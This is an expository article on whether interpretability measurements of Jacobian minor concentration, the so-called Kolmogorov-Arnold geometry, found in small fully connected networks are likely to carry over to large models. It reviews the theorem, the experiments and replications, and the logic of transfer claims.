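# Why interpretability measurements on small networks may not carry over to large models

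## Jacobians, minors and the question of scale

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of this work starts with small networks because a laptop can hold every weight, neuron and training example, which lets a researcher compute a quantity everywhere instead of at a few chosen points. The models most people use are many orders of magnitude larger. A finding transfers if it also holds in a network other than the one where it was first made, and whether measurements of internal structure transfer from small networks to large ones is largely an open question.

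In *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, Freedman and Mulligan (2025) made one such measurement on networks with three inputs and at most 32 hidden neurons. The measurement is a good test case because it has an exact definition, a theorem behind it and a complete small-scale version.

### The inner map and its Jacobian

A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), passes a list of numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the total. The layers between input and output are hidden layers. With one hidden layer, n inputs and m hidden neurons, the computation has two steps. The inner map takes the input x to the hidden layer:

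Φ(x) = σ(Ax + a)

Here A is the m-by-n matrix of weights, a is the list of biases, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. The outer map outputs a weighted sum of the m hidden values.

The Jacobian of the inner map at a data point x is the m-by-n matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row j and column i is the rate at which hidden neuron j changes when input i changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. By the chain rule,

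J(x) = D(x)A

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each neuron. The weights in A are the same for every input, while the slopes in D(x) vary. Freedman and Mulligan use the GELU activation, a smooth function that is close to the identity for large positive totals and nearly flat for strongly negative ones. If an input pushes neuron j into the flat region, all of row j nearly vanishes, and small changes to that input leave the neuron where it is.

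A row can also be close to zero for every input because the neuron's weights are tiny. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, point out that only the input-dependent mechanism resembles the construction in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, from which the measurement takes its name.

### Minors and how to tell that they are concentrated

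A row of the Jacobian describes how one neuron responds to each input. A minor of size k describes how k neurons respond together to k inputs. It is the determinant of the k-by-k submatrix where the neurons' rows cross the inputs' columns. Its sign records orientation, but Freedman and Mulligan found no meaningful pattern in the signs, so they work with absolute values. The minor matrix, also known as the k-th exterior power of the Jacobian, contains all minors of size k, with one row for each group of k neurons and one column for each group of k inputs. For k = 1, it is the Jacobian itself, up to signs.

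Geometrically, a minor measures how the map changes volume. The Jacobian carries a tiny k-dimensional box, with its edges along the k chosen inputs, to a slanted box in the m-dimensional hidden space. The absolute value of the minor is the volume of the slanted box's projection onto the axes of the k chosen neurons, divided by the volume of the original box. With two inputs and three hidden neurons, a small square becomes a parallelogram in three-dimensional space, and the absolute values of the three minors of size 2 are proportional to the areas of its projections onto the three coordinate planes.

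Suppose the Jacobian at some data point has rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The last column of the table gives the minors after the third neuron goes flat, which changes its row to (0, 0).

| Neurons | Determinant | Absolute value | With neuron 3 flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1·2 − 0·0 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1·1 − 0·1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0·1 − 2·1 = −2 | 2 | 0 |

The participation ratio condenses such a list into one number, the sum of the absolute minors divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, when only one minor is nonzero, to the square root of the number of minors, when all of them are equal in absolute value. In the example it equals (2 + 1 + 2)/√(4 + 1 + 4) = 5/3, or about 1.67. The maximum for three minors is √3, or about 1.73, so these are close to evenly spread. When neuron 3 goes flat, the ratio drops to 1. A low ratio indicates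 minor concentration, in which a few minors make up most of the total and the rest are near zero. For a whole dataset, researchers compute the ratio at each data point and average the results.

Papers differ on which quantity goes in the numerator. Freedman (2024) uses the reciprocal in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, which first proposed looking for minor concentration. Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025) do the same in *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*, a study of networks that classify handwritten digits. In both papers, a high value means the minors are concentrated.

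For a single hidden layer, J(x) = D(x)A, so each k × k minor of the Jacobian equals the corresponding minor of the weight matrix times the product of the slopes of the k neurons involved. One slope near zero therefore suppresses every minor that includes its neuron. Several moderately small slopes also multiply to a very small number, and this effect strengthens as k grows.

### The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

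In the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. For a continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube, the theorem reads

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ gⱼ( Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ) ), with j running from 1 to m and m ≥ 2n + 1.

This is a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, except that each connection has its own function instead of a weight. The same inner functions φᵢⱼ can be used for every continuous function f, and only the outer functions gⱼ depend on f.

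The zero rows come from the way the proof builds the inner functions. Actor and Knepley (2017) outline Kolmogorov's original argument in *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem*. Kolmogorov cuts the line into short intervals with narrow gaps between them, and makes 2n + 1 copies of this division, each shifted so that the gaps do not line up. With two inputs, each copy divides the unit square like city blocks with roads between them, and Arnold called these systems "towns". Each hidden neuron has its own town, and its value is almost constant on each block but differs from block to block. Because of the shifts, every point lies inside a block in at least n + 1 of the towns. Kolmogorov then repeats the procedure with finer and finer blocks.

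For n = 2 and m = 5, by this result, at least three of the five neurons are locally constant wherever the Jacobian exists, so at least three of its five rows are zero. Which three depends on the point. The largest possible minors have size 2, and each can be nonzero only if both of its rows are nonzero. At most two rows are nonzero, so at most one of the ten size-2 minors is nonzero. By the same argument, for any n, at least m − n rows are zero and at most one minor of size n is nonzero.

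The qualifier "at most" is needed because in most known constructions all the minors are zero at almost every point. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness* that the inner functions in these constructions resemble staircases whose derivatives vanish almost everywhere. A single active minor occurs in the versions with Lipschitz inner functions, meaning functions whose steepness has a fixed bound.

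The proof uses the locally constant neurons to approximate f. A constant value identifies the block, so an outer function can map that value to a guess about f. In Freedman and Mulligan's description, each of the m − n neurons that are constant near a given point contributes an equal share of the value of f. The sum of these guesses is a crude approximation, but its error is smaller than f by a fixed factor. Repeating the step with the error as the new target makes the approximation converge. This works only if the constant neurons outnumber the others, which requires m ≥ 2n + 1.

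Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether the theorem is relevant to machine learning. The inner functions are extremely rough, and Song and colleagues recall that exact representation fails if they have to be smooth. A layer with a smooth activation function therefore cannot reproduce them. Freedman accepts this objection to the theorem's statement but argues that the proof is more instructive. In the proof, the first layer does not depend on f. It gives the data a fine texture that makes the second step possible, and gradient descent might arrive at a similar split between layers.

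A GELU layer can only roughly resemble the ideal inner map. A layer with m neurons folds the input space at most m times, by about 45 degrees each time in Freedman and Mulligan's account, whereas the ideal map has unlimited 90-degree bends. Kolmogorov-Arnold (KA) geometry in a trained network is therefore a matter of degree. It means that the Jacobian has near-zero rows that change with the input, and that its minors are more concentrated than in a baseline network, usually the same network before training.

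### Why minors need a preferred basis

Minors depend on the choice of axes. A Jacobian with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) has size-2 minors 1, 0 and 0, and a participation ratio of 1. If we rotate the hidden space until the plane containing the image makes equal angles with all three axes, each minor has absolute value 1/√3, and the participation ratio rises from its minimum to its maximum. The rotation doesn't change how much the map stretches any vector, so the singular values, the standard rotation-invariant summary of a matrix, are still 1 and 1. Freedman and Mulligan cite this dependence on the basis as the reason numerical linear algebra rarely discusses minors.

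To explain minor concentration, we therefore need a reason why the neuron basis, the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron, is special. The activation function provides one. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network without activation functions, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Its second layer can undo any rotation of the hidden layer, so the output stays the same and no set of axes is special. With an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, this no longer holds, because rotating before applying the function generally gives a different result from rotating afterwards.

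*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides experimental support for the idea. It describes networks with new activation functions that privilege different directions, and after training the activations clustered only around those directions. This makes the neuron basis a sensible place to look in a layer with an ordinary activation function, but *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that the features a network represents often don't lie along single neurons.

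### Freedman's conjecture about concepts

Freedman's 2024 note proposes searching the Jacobians between the layers of trained networks for minors that are more concentrated than those of random matrices. It also proposes raising or lowering the concentration during training to see how this affects learning. Both proposals rest on the conjecture that concentrated minors appear where "concepts are gelling", meaning that a later layer is assembling a new abstraction from earlier ones. Freedman expects that encouraging concentration would speed up learning at some stages but could do harm at others, if a concept becomes fixed too early.

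In a thought experiment, a network analyzes a picture of a face. One layer has four neurons that encode lines, and the next has three neurons, a, b and c, that encode features. There are three pairs of feature neurons and six pairs of line neurons, which gives 18 minors of size 2. Suppose the six minors for the pair bc are large and the other twelve are near zero. In Freedman's interpretation, each pair detects one part of the face: ab an eye, bc a nose and ca a mouth. The lines in the picture suggest a nose, so varying them moves the pair bc, while the other two pairs stay in their resting states.

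The participation ratio would only partly capture this pattern. Six equal minors out of 18 give a ratio of √6, or about 2.4, against a maximum of about 4.2. Freedman recommends additional measures that detect a whole heavy row or column of the minor matrix.

The example is a weaker illustration of joint behavior than it looks. If the minors for ab and ca were exactly zero and those for bc were not, row a of the Jacobian would have to be zero. Otherwise rows b and c would both be multiples of row a, and the bc minors would be zero too. One silent neuron therefore produces the whole pattern, and it can already be seen in the Jacobian's entries. Minors add information when rows are nonzero but nearly proportional, which is why Freedman and Mulligan count such cases separately. Their experiments found KA geometry after training on a suitably hard function, but the targets were simple functions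 of three variables, so the experiments test whether concentration arises and not whether it marks a concept. Freedman also cautions that a network may spread information across many neurons, where low-order minors would miss it.

### Three obstacles to measuring large models

With three inputs and 32 hidden neurons, a Jacobian has 96 minors of size 1, 1,488 of size 2 and 4,960 of size 3. Fernández and colleagues computed all of them at every test point. The counts grow combinatorially with network size. The 784 pixels of a small digit image form about 80 million groups of three, and each group can be paired with any three neurons, so Vanherreweghe and colleagues had to sample the minors. Fernández and colleagues consider exact computation infeasible for networks of realistic size.

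The number of minors is only part of the problem. In their closing discussion, Freedman and Mulligan describe their work as a foundation laid in "laptop-sized models", where they could process nearly all the relevant data. They name three difficulties in checking the findings on large models.

The first problem is "a combinatorial explosion of places to look". A deep network has a Jacobian for every pair of layers, which contains the derivatives of the later layer with respect to the earlier one. Each Jacobian has minors of many sizes, and training may shape the layers in parallel or one by one.

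The second concerns data. Nobody can run a large model on every relevant input, so researchers have to use a sample, and Freedman and Mulligan warn of selection bias.

The third is the variety of architectures. They list fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks, as well as networks coupled to tools. They nevertheless expect to begin mapping how, when and where KA geometry emerges in large models. Vanherreweghe and colleagues studied digit classifiers that were still small and fully connected. They left convolutional, residual and attention-based networks to later work, and acknowledged that the pattern might be an artifact of simple tasks.

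## What has been measured in small fully connected networks

The laptop-sized experiments that Freedman and Mulligan hope to extend to large models use very simple tasks. Each network has three inputs, one hidden layer of 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and one output. It learns a function from 1,000 points, with every input between −1 and 1.

There are three target functions. The "xor" target is the product sin(πx₁)·sin(πx₂)·sin(πx₃), a continuous version of the logical exclusive-or. Its sign flips whenever one input changes sign, so a network needs all three inputs to predict it. The linear target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The random target assigns an arbitrary number between −1 and 1 to each point, so a network can only memorize the values.

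For each target and width, Freedman and Mulligan trained four networks from different random seeds. They reused the same starting weights for all three targets, so differences between targets cannot come from the initialization. They trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for up to 10,000 passes through the data, stopping early after 50 passes without improvement.

Each update used a batch of 250 examples, roughly the critical batch size for xor. The critical batch size is the fewest examples a network can process to reach a given performance, divided by the fewest updates it can take to reach it. Training at this size balances the amount of computation against training time. Freedman and Mulligan wanted a setting that also makes sense for large models, although a thousand examples fit easily into one batch.

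Performance is reported as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a network that always outputs the average target. On xor, the average training R² rose with width, from 0.38 with four neurons, through 0.69 and 0.94, to 0.985 with 32. It was 1.00 at every width for the linear target and never exceeded 0.021 for the random target.

### Zero rows

A row of a trained network's Jacobian is rarely exactly zero, so counting zero rows requires a cutoff. Freedman and Mulligan set the cutoff using the untrained network. They average the absolute values in each of its rows, pool these averages over all examples, and choose a cutoff that a small share of them, say 1%, fall below. A row of the trained network counts as zero if its average absolute value is below that cutoff. Since 1% of the untrained network's rows also count as zero, the false-positive rate is 1%, and the trained network's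 share of zero rows is informative only if it is clearly higher.

The cutoff for larger minors has to allow more false positives. If 1% of single neurons count as zero by mistake, about 3% of groups of three neurons contain at least one of them, so the size-3 cutoff allows about 3% false positives. With three inputs there is only one way to choose three of them, so each row of the size-3 minor matrix is a single minor. The table gives the share of these rows that counted as zero in networks with 32 neurons.

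| False-positive rate per Jacobian row | Expected at size 3 | Xor | Linear | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 2.07% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.82% | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 12.34% | 3.67% | 4.95% |

At the loosest cutoff, the xor networks had four times as many zero rows as expected, and at the strictest, more than 60 times as many. The networks were still far from the ideal Kolmogorov-Arnold map, in which at most one of the 4,960 size-3 minors would be nonzero. Freedman and Mulligan consider the excess itself important, not its exact size.

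They also checked whether these rows changed with the input, as KA geometry requires, or belonged to neurons with tiny weights. They called a row consistently zero if it fell below the cutoff for at least 99% of the examples, and found almost no such rows at a batch size of 250. The excess therefore came from the slopes of the activation function.

Counting dependent zeros separates the behavior of groups from that of single neurons. A pair of neurons is a dependent zero if its size-2 row is near zero but neither neuron's own row is, which happens when the two neurons' rows are nearly proportional. A group of three is a dependent zero if its row is near zero but none of its three pairs' rows is. At the 1% cutoff, 2.36% of pairs in the xor networks were dependent zeros, compared with 1.05% for the linear target and 1.53% for the random one. For groups of three, the xor rate was 1.12%, no higher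 than the 1.13% for the linear target and 1.58% for the random one. The xor networks had a higher rate at size 3 only with stricter cutoffs, and the difference was small.

Most of the zero minors therefore come from individual neurons that have gone flat. This is encouraging for work on large models, because the number of neurons grows far more slowly than the number of groups. It also weakens the case for measuring minors, since counting flat neurons would recover much of this signal.

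### Participation ratios

The participation ratios for 32 neurons show a clearer effect of minor size.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.29 | 18.64 | 27.25 |
| Linear | 6.31 | 18.64 | 26.62 |
| Random | 5.67 | 15.42 | 20.97 |
| Xor | 6.08 | 13.26 | 16.24 |
| Maximum possible | 9.80 | 38.57 | 70.43 |

Training on xor lowered the ratio by 3% for minors of size 1 (the entries of the Jacobian), 29% for size 2 and 40% for size 3. Measuring only the entries would have missed almost all of the change. The drop grows with size partly because larger minors multiply more slopes together.

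The linear target left the participation ratios nearly unchanged, so training alone does not concentrate minors. The results for the random target are harder to interpret. Freedman and Mulligan describe the networks trained on it as statistically similar to their initial state at this batch size, but this description fits the zero-row counts better than the participation ratios. The size-3 ratio fell by 23%, more than half the drop for xor, although these networks had learned essentially nothing. At size 1 they were even more concentrated than the xor networks.

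### Random rotations and column divergence

Freedman and Mulligan test whether the size of the largest minors depends on the neuron axes, which a low participation ratio does not show. For each of 400 random rotations of the hidden space, they recompute the minors and record the largest. The random rotation ratio is the largest original minor divided by the average of these recorded values. If the image of some group of inputs lies along a few neuron axes, rotation spreads it over many more and the ratio exceeds 1.

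The measure was calibrated on artificial Jacobians with three inputs and seven neurons. When each input drives exactly one neuron, the ratio is 1.48 at size 1, 1.80 at size 2 and 2.61 at size 3. With independent Gaussian entries, it is 0.99, 0.82 and 0.84.

The untrained networks, however, already had ratios of roughly 1, 2 and 3 for the three sizes. A raw ratio above 1 is therefore not evidence of learning, and a trained network's ratio is useful only when normalized against the untrained network's. After this normalization, all the trained networks had ratios near 1 at size 1. At sizes 2 and 3, the xor networks had clearly higher ratios than the others, and these were above 1 at every width.

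Column divergence measures changes in typical minors rather than the largest ones. Each column of the minor matrix lists the responses of all groups of neurons to one group of inputs. Freedman and Mulligan turn each column into a probability distribution with the softmax function, which exponentiates every entry and divides by the total. They then compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the untrained network's column to the trained one's. The distributions were almost uniform before training. They stayed almost uniform for the linear and random targets but became less uniform for xor, and at sizes 2 and 3 the divergence increased with network width.

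Softmax makes column divergence sensitive to the overall size of the minors as well as to their pattern. A column with entries 1, 0 and 0 becomes the probabilities 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Multiplying every entry by five changes the probabilities to 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, even though the participation ratio is 1 in both cases. A rise in column divergence can therefore mean that the minors have grown without becoming more concentrated. Freedman and Mulligan acknowledge that the measure mixes the two effects and regard the random rotation ratio as the purer measure of alignment with the axes.

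Training also widened the spread of the minors. In the 32-neuron xor networks, the 99th percentile of the size-3 minors was 10⁴ times the 1st percentile before training and 10⁴⁵ times after. Freedman and Mulligan relate this to the rough inner functions in Kolmogorov's original proof, whose derivatives blow up. But the largest size-3 minor grew only about tenfold, so nearly all of the widening must have come from small minors becoming far smaller.

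### How hard the task has to be

KA geometry appeared for a target that the networks could learn with effort, but mostly did not appear for a trivial target or an impossible one. Freedman and Mulligan call the range between these extremes a "Goldilocks regime". To map it, they replaced sin(πxᵢ) with sin(λπxᵢ) in the xor target and varied λ from 0.5 to 1.5. A larger λ makes the function oscillate faster. Networks with 32 neurons learned the target easily up to λ of about 1.2 and performed worse above that. There was a noticeable excess of zero rows for λ between about 0.7 and 1.2.

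They found that the pattern disappears entirely as λ approaches zero and the target approaches a multiple of x₁x₂x₃. Because this product is nonlinear, the result suggests that KA geometry does not accompany every use of the activation function's bend. The linear comparison alone could not show this, since fitting a linear target does not require any neuron to go flat.

A second family of targets, bell-shaped bumps of varying width centered on the origin, had a similar intermediate range. These bumps never change sign, so the number of zero crossings in the target cannot explain the pattern.

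In the 32-neuron xor networks, the excess of zero rows appeared when the training R² reached about 0.5, and then grew steadily. The participation ratio, the rotation ratio and the column divergence changed at about the same point or slightly earlier. Among networks of different widths, the participation ratio fell noticeably only in those that ended with an R² above 0.5. Freedman and Mulligan plotted the measures against R² rather than time. The networks passed through low values of R² quickly and spent much longer on the final improvements, so an R² of 0.5 does not mark the halfway point of training.

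Concentration rose with performance only up to an R² of about 0.85. Beyond that, the three minor measures retreated somewhat from their extremes while the networks continued to improve. In the λ experiments, the extreme came near λ = 1.2, where R² was also about 0.85. Freedman and Mulligan do not know why this happens, but they suggest that the hidden layer may be forming a more general map than a linear output can use.

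The xor target is a product of functions of single inputs, so its structure lines up with the input axes. In one experiment, Freedman and Mulligan rotated the inputs before applying the target function, using ten different random rotations. The zero rows, participation ratios and column divergences stayed about the same. The normalized rotation ratios remained above 1 but fell by about a factor of ten. The pattern therefore does not require a target aligned with the input axes, but much of the strongest alignment signal depended on having one, and real data seldom come in coordinates that suit the task so well.

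### An independent repetition

Fernández and colleagues repeated the xor experiment with 8 and 32 neurons, four seeds and the same batch size. They used 4,096 training points, a different random initialization and a fixed 500 passes through the data. With 32 neurons, the average size-3 participation ratio on new data fell from 42.17 to 4.94, and R² reached 0.93.

The ratio fell, as in Freedman and Mulligan's original result, but to 12% of its starting value rather than 60%. The starting values also differ, probably because of the initialization. Fernández and colleagues began with weights about a third as large, which keeps every neuron near the middle of its activation function, where the slopes are similar. The minors are then more evenly spread at the start, so training can concentrate them further. A change measured relative to the untrained network therefore depends partly on that network's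 initialization.

Their measurements also raise doubts about the mechanism. They counted neurons whose input weights had shrunk to less than a hundred-millionth of the largest weight in the layer. There were none before pass 65, an average of 13.25 out of 32 by pass 227, and 5.25 by the end. Concentration peaked at almost the same time as this count, at an R² between 0.84 and 0.86. Such neurons might explain the extreme in the original experiment, but Freedman and Mulligan found almost none at this batch size. The two setups differ in several respects, and neither paper isolates the one responsible.

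Dead neurons cannot account for the whole effect. If five of the 32 neurons are dead, the remaining 27 form 2,925 groups of three, and equal minors would give a participation ratio of 54, but the observed value was about 5. The share of neurons with nearly flat slopes at a given test point also rose, from 0.1% to 11.4%, as KA geometry would require. But if flat neurons were scattered independently, about 70% of groups of three would contain none of them. Much of the concentration must therefore come from moderately small slopes and from unequal weights. Unequal weights lower the participation ratio at every input alike, and the ratio cannot show whether a low value comes from them or from the input-dependent pattern.

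In the repetition, the concentration began to rise earlier than in the original. By the 19th pass it had already risen by the equivalent of a fall in the participation ratio from about 42 to 30, while the predictions were still no better than predicting a constant.

### Batch size and random targets

When Freedman and Mulligan varied the batch size from 32 to all 1,000 examples, the xor networks kept about the same share of input-dependent zero rows. Batches of 32 and 64 also produced a second group of rows that were near zero for almost every example, and these belonged to the neurons with the smallest weights. Large negative biases could also have made neurons inactive, but only about half of the consistently zero rows had a negative bias. Freedman and Mulligan say they do not really understand why small batches make neurons inactive.

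Other work connects neuron death to the noise in small batches. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) reports that noise from single-example gradients killed neurons faster than symmetric random noise did. With Adam, more than 99% of the neurons that died never recovered. But in the repetition by Fernández and colleagues, the number of near-dead neurons fell by more than half late in training, so neuron death is not always permanent.

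The amount of collapse also does not always follow batch size in a simple way. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) tracked how many neurons in each layer of two convolutional image classifiers remained independent of one another, and reports that this number shifted in complex ways with batch size. The optimizer may matter too. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) analyze how Adam's settings influence the sharpness of the solutions it finds. They predict that the effect of one setting reverses between small and large batches, at a scale closely related to the critical batch size. They did not study Jacobian minors, but their result suggests that a batch size of 250 may be close to a point where Adam's behavior changes.

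Networks trained on the random target with batches of 32 and 64 had many zero rows, but 97% and 95% of those rows, respectively, came from dead neurons. With batches of 128 or more, no neurons were dead, and at 250 the zero rows showed little sign of KA geometry. With all 1,000 examples in each batch, however, the measures were nearly indistinguishable from those for xor. These networks had developed KA geometry by every measure, although their R² was still close to zero, which means they had not learned the task.

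Freedman and Mulligan suspected that the hidden layer had prepared the data usefully and that the linear output was too weak to take advantage of it. They tested this in two stages:

1. They trained an ordinary 32-neuron network on the random target, discarded its output and froze its hidden layer.
2. They fed the 32 values from that frozen layer into a new network with its own hidden layer, and trained the new network from scratch on the same random target.

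In the bootstrapped model, a second network sits on the trained hidden layer of the first. This model memorized a noteworthy part of the random list only when the first network had trained on the full batch, which is also when KA geometry had appeared. A control tested whether the extra parameters were responsible by placing the same second network on an untrained hidden layer, and it did worse. A single hidden layer enlarged to 264 neurons did worse still. An ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained together, memorized the list reasonably well.

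The test supports their claim that the full-batch pattern is real and that R² can miss it. It also shows that the pattern can appear without the model learning anything general, because none of these models predicted new random values better than chance. A search for KA geometry in a large model could therefore find it in layers that help the model memorize. The experiment doesn't settle the role of batch size, because going from batches of 32 to the full dataset reduces gradient noise but also cuts the number of updates per pass from 32 to one.

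### Handwritten digits

The study of digit classifiers introduced earlier is a first step toward realistic data. Its networks take the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and have two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 neurons. The researchers trained five networks at each width for 200 passes through the data and measured them every tenth pass. For the measurements, they used 512 images and a random sample of the minors, and they compared each network with a saved copy of its untrained state.

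Minor concentration increased during training here too. The signal was stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second, and in wider networks. The researchers found the same qualitative pattern whether they took the minors from neighborhoods of seven pixels, from the full image, or from pixels chosen to lie far apart, so they call the geometry "scale-agnostic".

Some of that uniformity follows from the architecture. A flat neuron suppresses all its minors, whichever pixels they use, and a fully connected layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. Flat neurons would therefore produce concentration at every spatial scale even if the network had learned nothing about how pixels are arranged in an image.

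In a second training procedure, the researchers altered the images spatially to vary the training data. The pattern persisted, but the ratios of trained to untrained concentration were about 30% lower. The researchers suggest that networks exposed to more variation need less extreme geometry to perform about as well. If so, the strength of the pattern depends on the training data as well as the network, and large models train on data far more varied than shifted or distorted digits.

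The link to the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem is looser in the digit classifiers than in the three-input networks. For n inputs, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 hidden neurons. With three inputs the minimum is seven, and all but the narrowest of Freedman and Mulligan's networks meet it. With 784 inputs it is 1,569, about six times the width of the largest digit classifier. The digit classifiers have fewer hidden neurons than inputs, so their flat neurons cannot outnumber their inputs, and the proof's method of averaging over a flat majority has no direct counterpart in them. The analogy could still hold if digit images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

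The digit networks are also only one layer deeper than the originals. For both hidden layers, the researchers took the Jacobian with respect to the input image, so the results do not cover the map from the first hidden layer to the second. Most layer pairs in a deep model are pairs of hidden layers like this one. All the networks in both studies are fully connected, so the results provide no direct evidence about other architectures.

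### Does the pattern help networks learn?

The evidence so far is mostly correlational. Concentration rises with performance across widths, during most of training and across much of the range of task difficulty. These correlations could all arise because KA geometry is a by-product of a good fit. To fit a sufficiently complicated function, different neurons have to respond in different regions of the input space, and a neuron that responds only in some regions is flat in the others.

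The early rise that Fernández and colleagues observed is consistent with a causal role but does not establish one. Their networks began with small weights, and as the weights grow, the slopes spread out and the minors become less equal. This can happen before the output layer has learned to use the hidden values.

The bootstrapped test comes closer to testing causation because it varies the first layer while keeping the design of the second network fixed. However, a hidden layer trained on the full batch differs from an untrained one in more than how concentrated its minors are. A stronger control would use a layer with weights of the same overall size but without the concentrated minors.

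Freedman's original plan included raising or lowering minor concentration during training by alternating ordinary steps with steps that follow its gradient or go against it. Freedman and Mulligan briefly mention seeing hints that adding a term to the training objective to discourage concentration "can prevent learning", but they give no numbers and do not describe the experiment. They add that encouraging concentration will require considerable care.

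Even a well-documented failure to learn would be hard to interpret, because a penalty that stops neurons from going flat also restricts how the network can use its activation function. In the extreme case, where every slope stays constant, the hidden layer is a linear map plus a constant, and no such network can learn xor. The informative comparison would be with a penalty that constrains the activation function equally but leaves the minors free to concentrate.

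The other obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Freedman and Mulligan call their "greatest concern". Adding the gradient of a concentration measure to every training step looks "fantastically costly" to them, so an intervention might be impractical in a large model even if they knew where to apply it. They suggest a substitute that needs less computation, an activation function with a small ripple, such as x + 0.1 sin(10x). Its slope, 1 + cos(10x), varies between 0 and 2, so each neuron's response repeatedly flattens as its input changes. Earlier attempts to train networks with oscillating activation functions had mixed results. Freedman and Mulligan think this might be enough if researchers know at which layers and stages of training to apply it.

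## What it means for a finding to transfer

Suppose a researcher measures minors throughout a large language model and announces that KA geometry transfers. The announcement could mean any of five things:

1. Researchers can compute the measurement in the large model.
2. A given value means the same there as in a small network.
3. The pattern is present in the large model.
4. The pattern has the same relation to learning or behavior.
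5. The pattern has the same cause.

Results from small networks show that each of these claims can be true while the next one is false. For example, the participation ratio can be computed for a network of any width, but Fernández and colleagues point out that its maximum grows with the number of hidden neurons. With three inputs, the largest possible ratio for size-3 minors is about 7.5 with 8 neurons and 70.4 with 32. A ratio of 7 would therefore mean that the minors are nearly equal in the narrow network but strongly concentrated in the wide one.

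A pattern found in one network may not appear in another of the same width. In Freedman and Mulligan's experiments, training concentrated the minors when the target was xor but not when it was linear.

The pattern can also recur without the same relation to performance. In the three-input experiments, wider networks predicted xor better and had more concentrated minors. Vanherreweghe and colleagues also found more concentration in wider digit classifiers, but every width reached about 98% accuracy on test images. Training still produced the pattern, but more concentration no longer went with better performance.

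Finally, the same relation can have different causes. Concentration rose with performance in both xor experiments, but near-dead neurons probably contributed to that relation only in the repetition by Fernández and colleagues.

Which claim matters depends on the purpose. To use concentration as an indicator of progress during training, a researcher needs it to have a stable relation to learning, whatever the cause. Predicting what will happen in a model that nobody has measured requires a reason to think the same cause is at work there.

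### The argument from small networks to large ones

The case for expecting KA geometry in large models, and for trusting a search that finds it, has four premises:

1. The pattern appears in small networks when they learn.
2. Its cause is something that large networks share, not low input dimension or a single hidden layer.
3. The measure captures the same property in small and large networks.
4. The places and data that researchers examine in the large model are representative.

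Premises 1 and 2 together predict that large models develop the pattern. Premises 3 and 4 concern testing that prediction, which has its own difficulties, including the changing range of the measures and the number of layers and inputs a researcher could choose. If a search found no concentration, that result alone would not show whether the pattern was absent or the measurement had missed it.

The small-scale evidence supports premise 1 only for targets of intermediate difficulty. The full-batch networks trained on random values developed the pattern without learning their target. A large model is trained on many targets at once, some trivial for it and some too hard for it to learn, so we can't infer from these results how much concentration to expect from that mixture.

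The main objection is to premise 2. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, only the hidden layer is nonlinear, so it has to supply all the complexity of the target. Freedman and Mulligan use this fact to explain why some derivatives grew so large in their networks. In the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, either the inner or the outer functions can be rough, and constructions with smoother inner functions need rougher outer ones. In Freedman and Mulligan's networks, the outer map is linear and "cannot share any 'wild' behavior". A deep network has many nonlinear layers after the first, and could spread the complexity across them so thinly that no single layer shows much concentration.

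Low input dimension may also matter. The effect was strongest for size-3 minors, which involve every input when there are only three, but only a tiny fraction of the inputs in a layer with thousands.

The results from the digit classifiers partly address this concern. These networks have 784 inputs and a second nonlinear layer, so the first layer did not have to do all the nonlinear processing. Its minors still became concentrated, and more strongly than those of the second layer. Vanherreweghe and colleagues take this as support for the idea that KA geometry prepares data for later processing. They explain the weaker signal in the second layer as a residue that survives a linear map, but that layer has its own GELU activation and could have produced some concentration independently.

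This reply shows that the pattern doesn't require three inputs or a single hidden layer, but it doesn't establish the cause. Because the digit classifiers are too narrow for the theorem's construction, something more general may be responsible. That would make the pattern more likely to appear in other networks but weaken the connection to Kolmogorov's proof. If the connection holds only because digit images vary in few independent ways, the effective input dimension is much lower than 784, which somewhat weakens the reply to the objection.

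### Which aspects of a mechanism carry over

Interpretability researchers who explain how one language model performs a task often want to know whether the explanation applies to other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a sampling problem. A model instance is a particular architecture with particular starting weights and training data. Researchers study a few instances and hope to learn about a population, but they rarely specify which population they mean or why their sample represents it.

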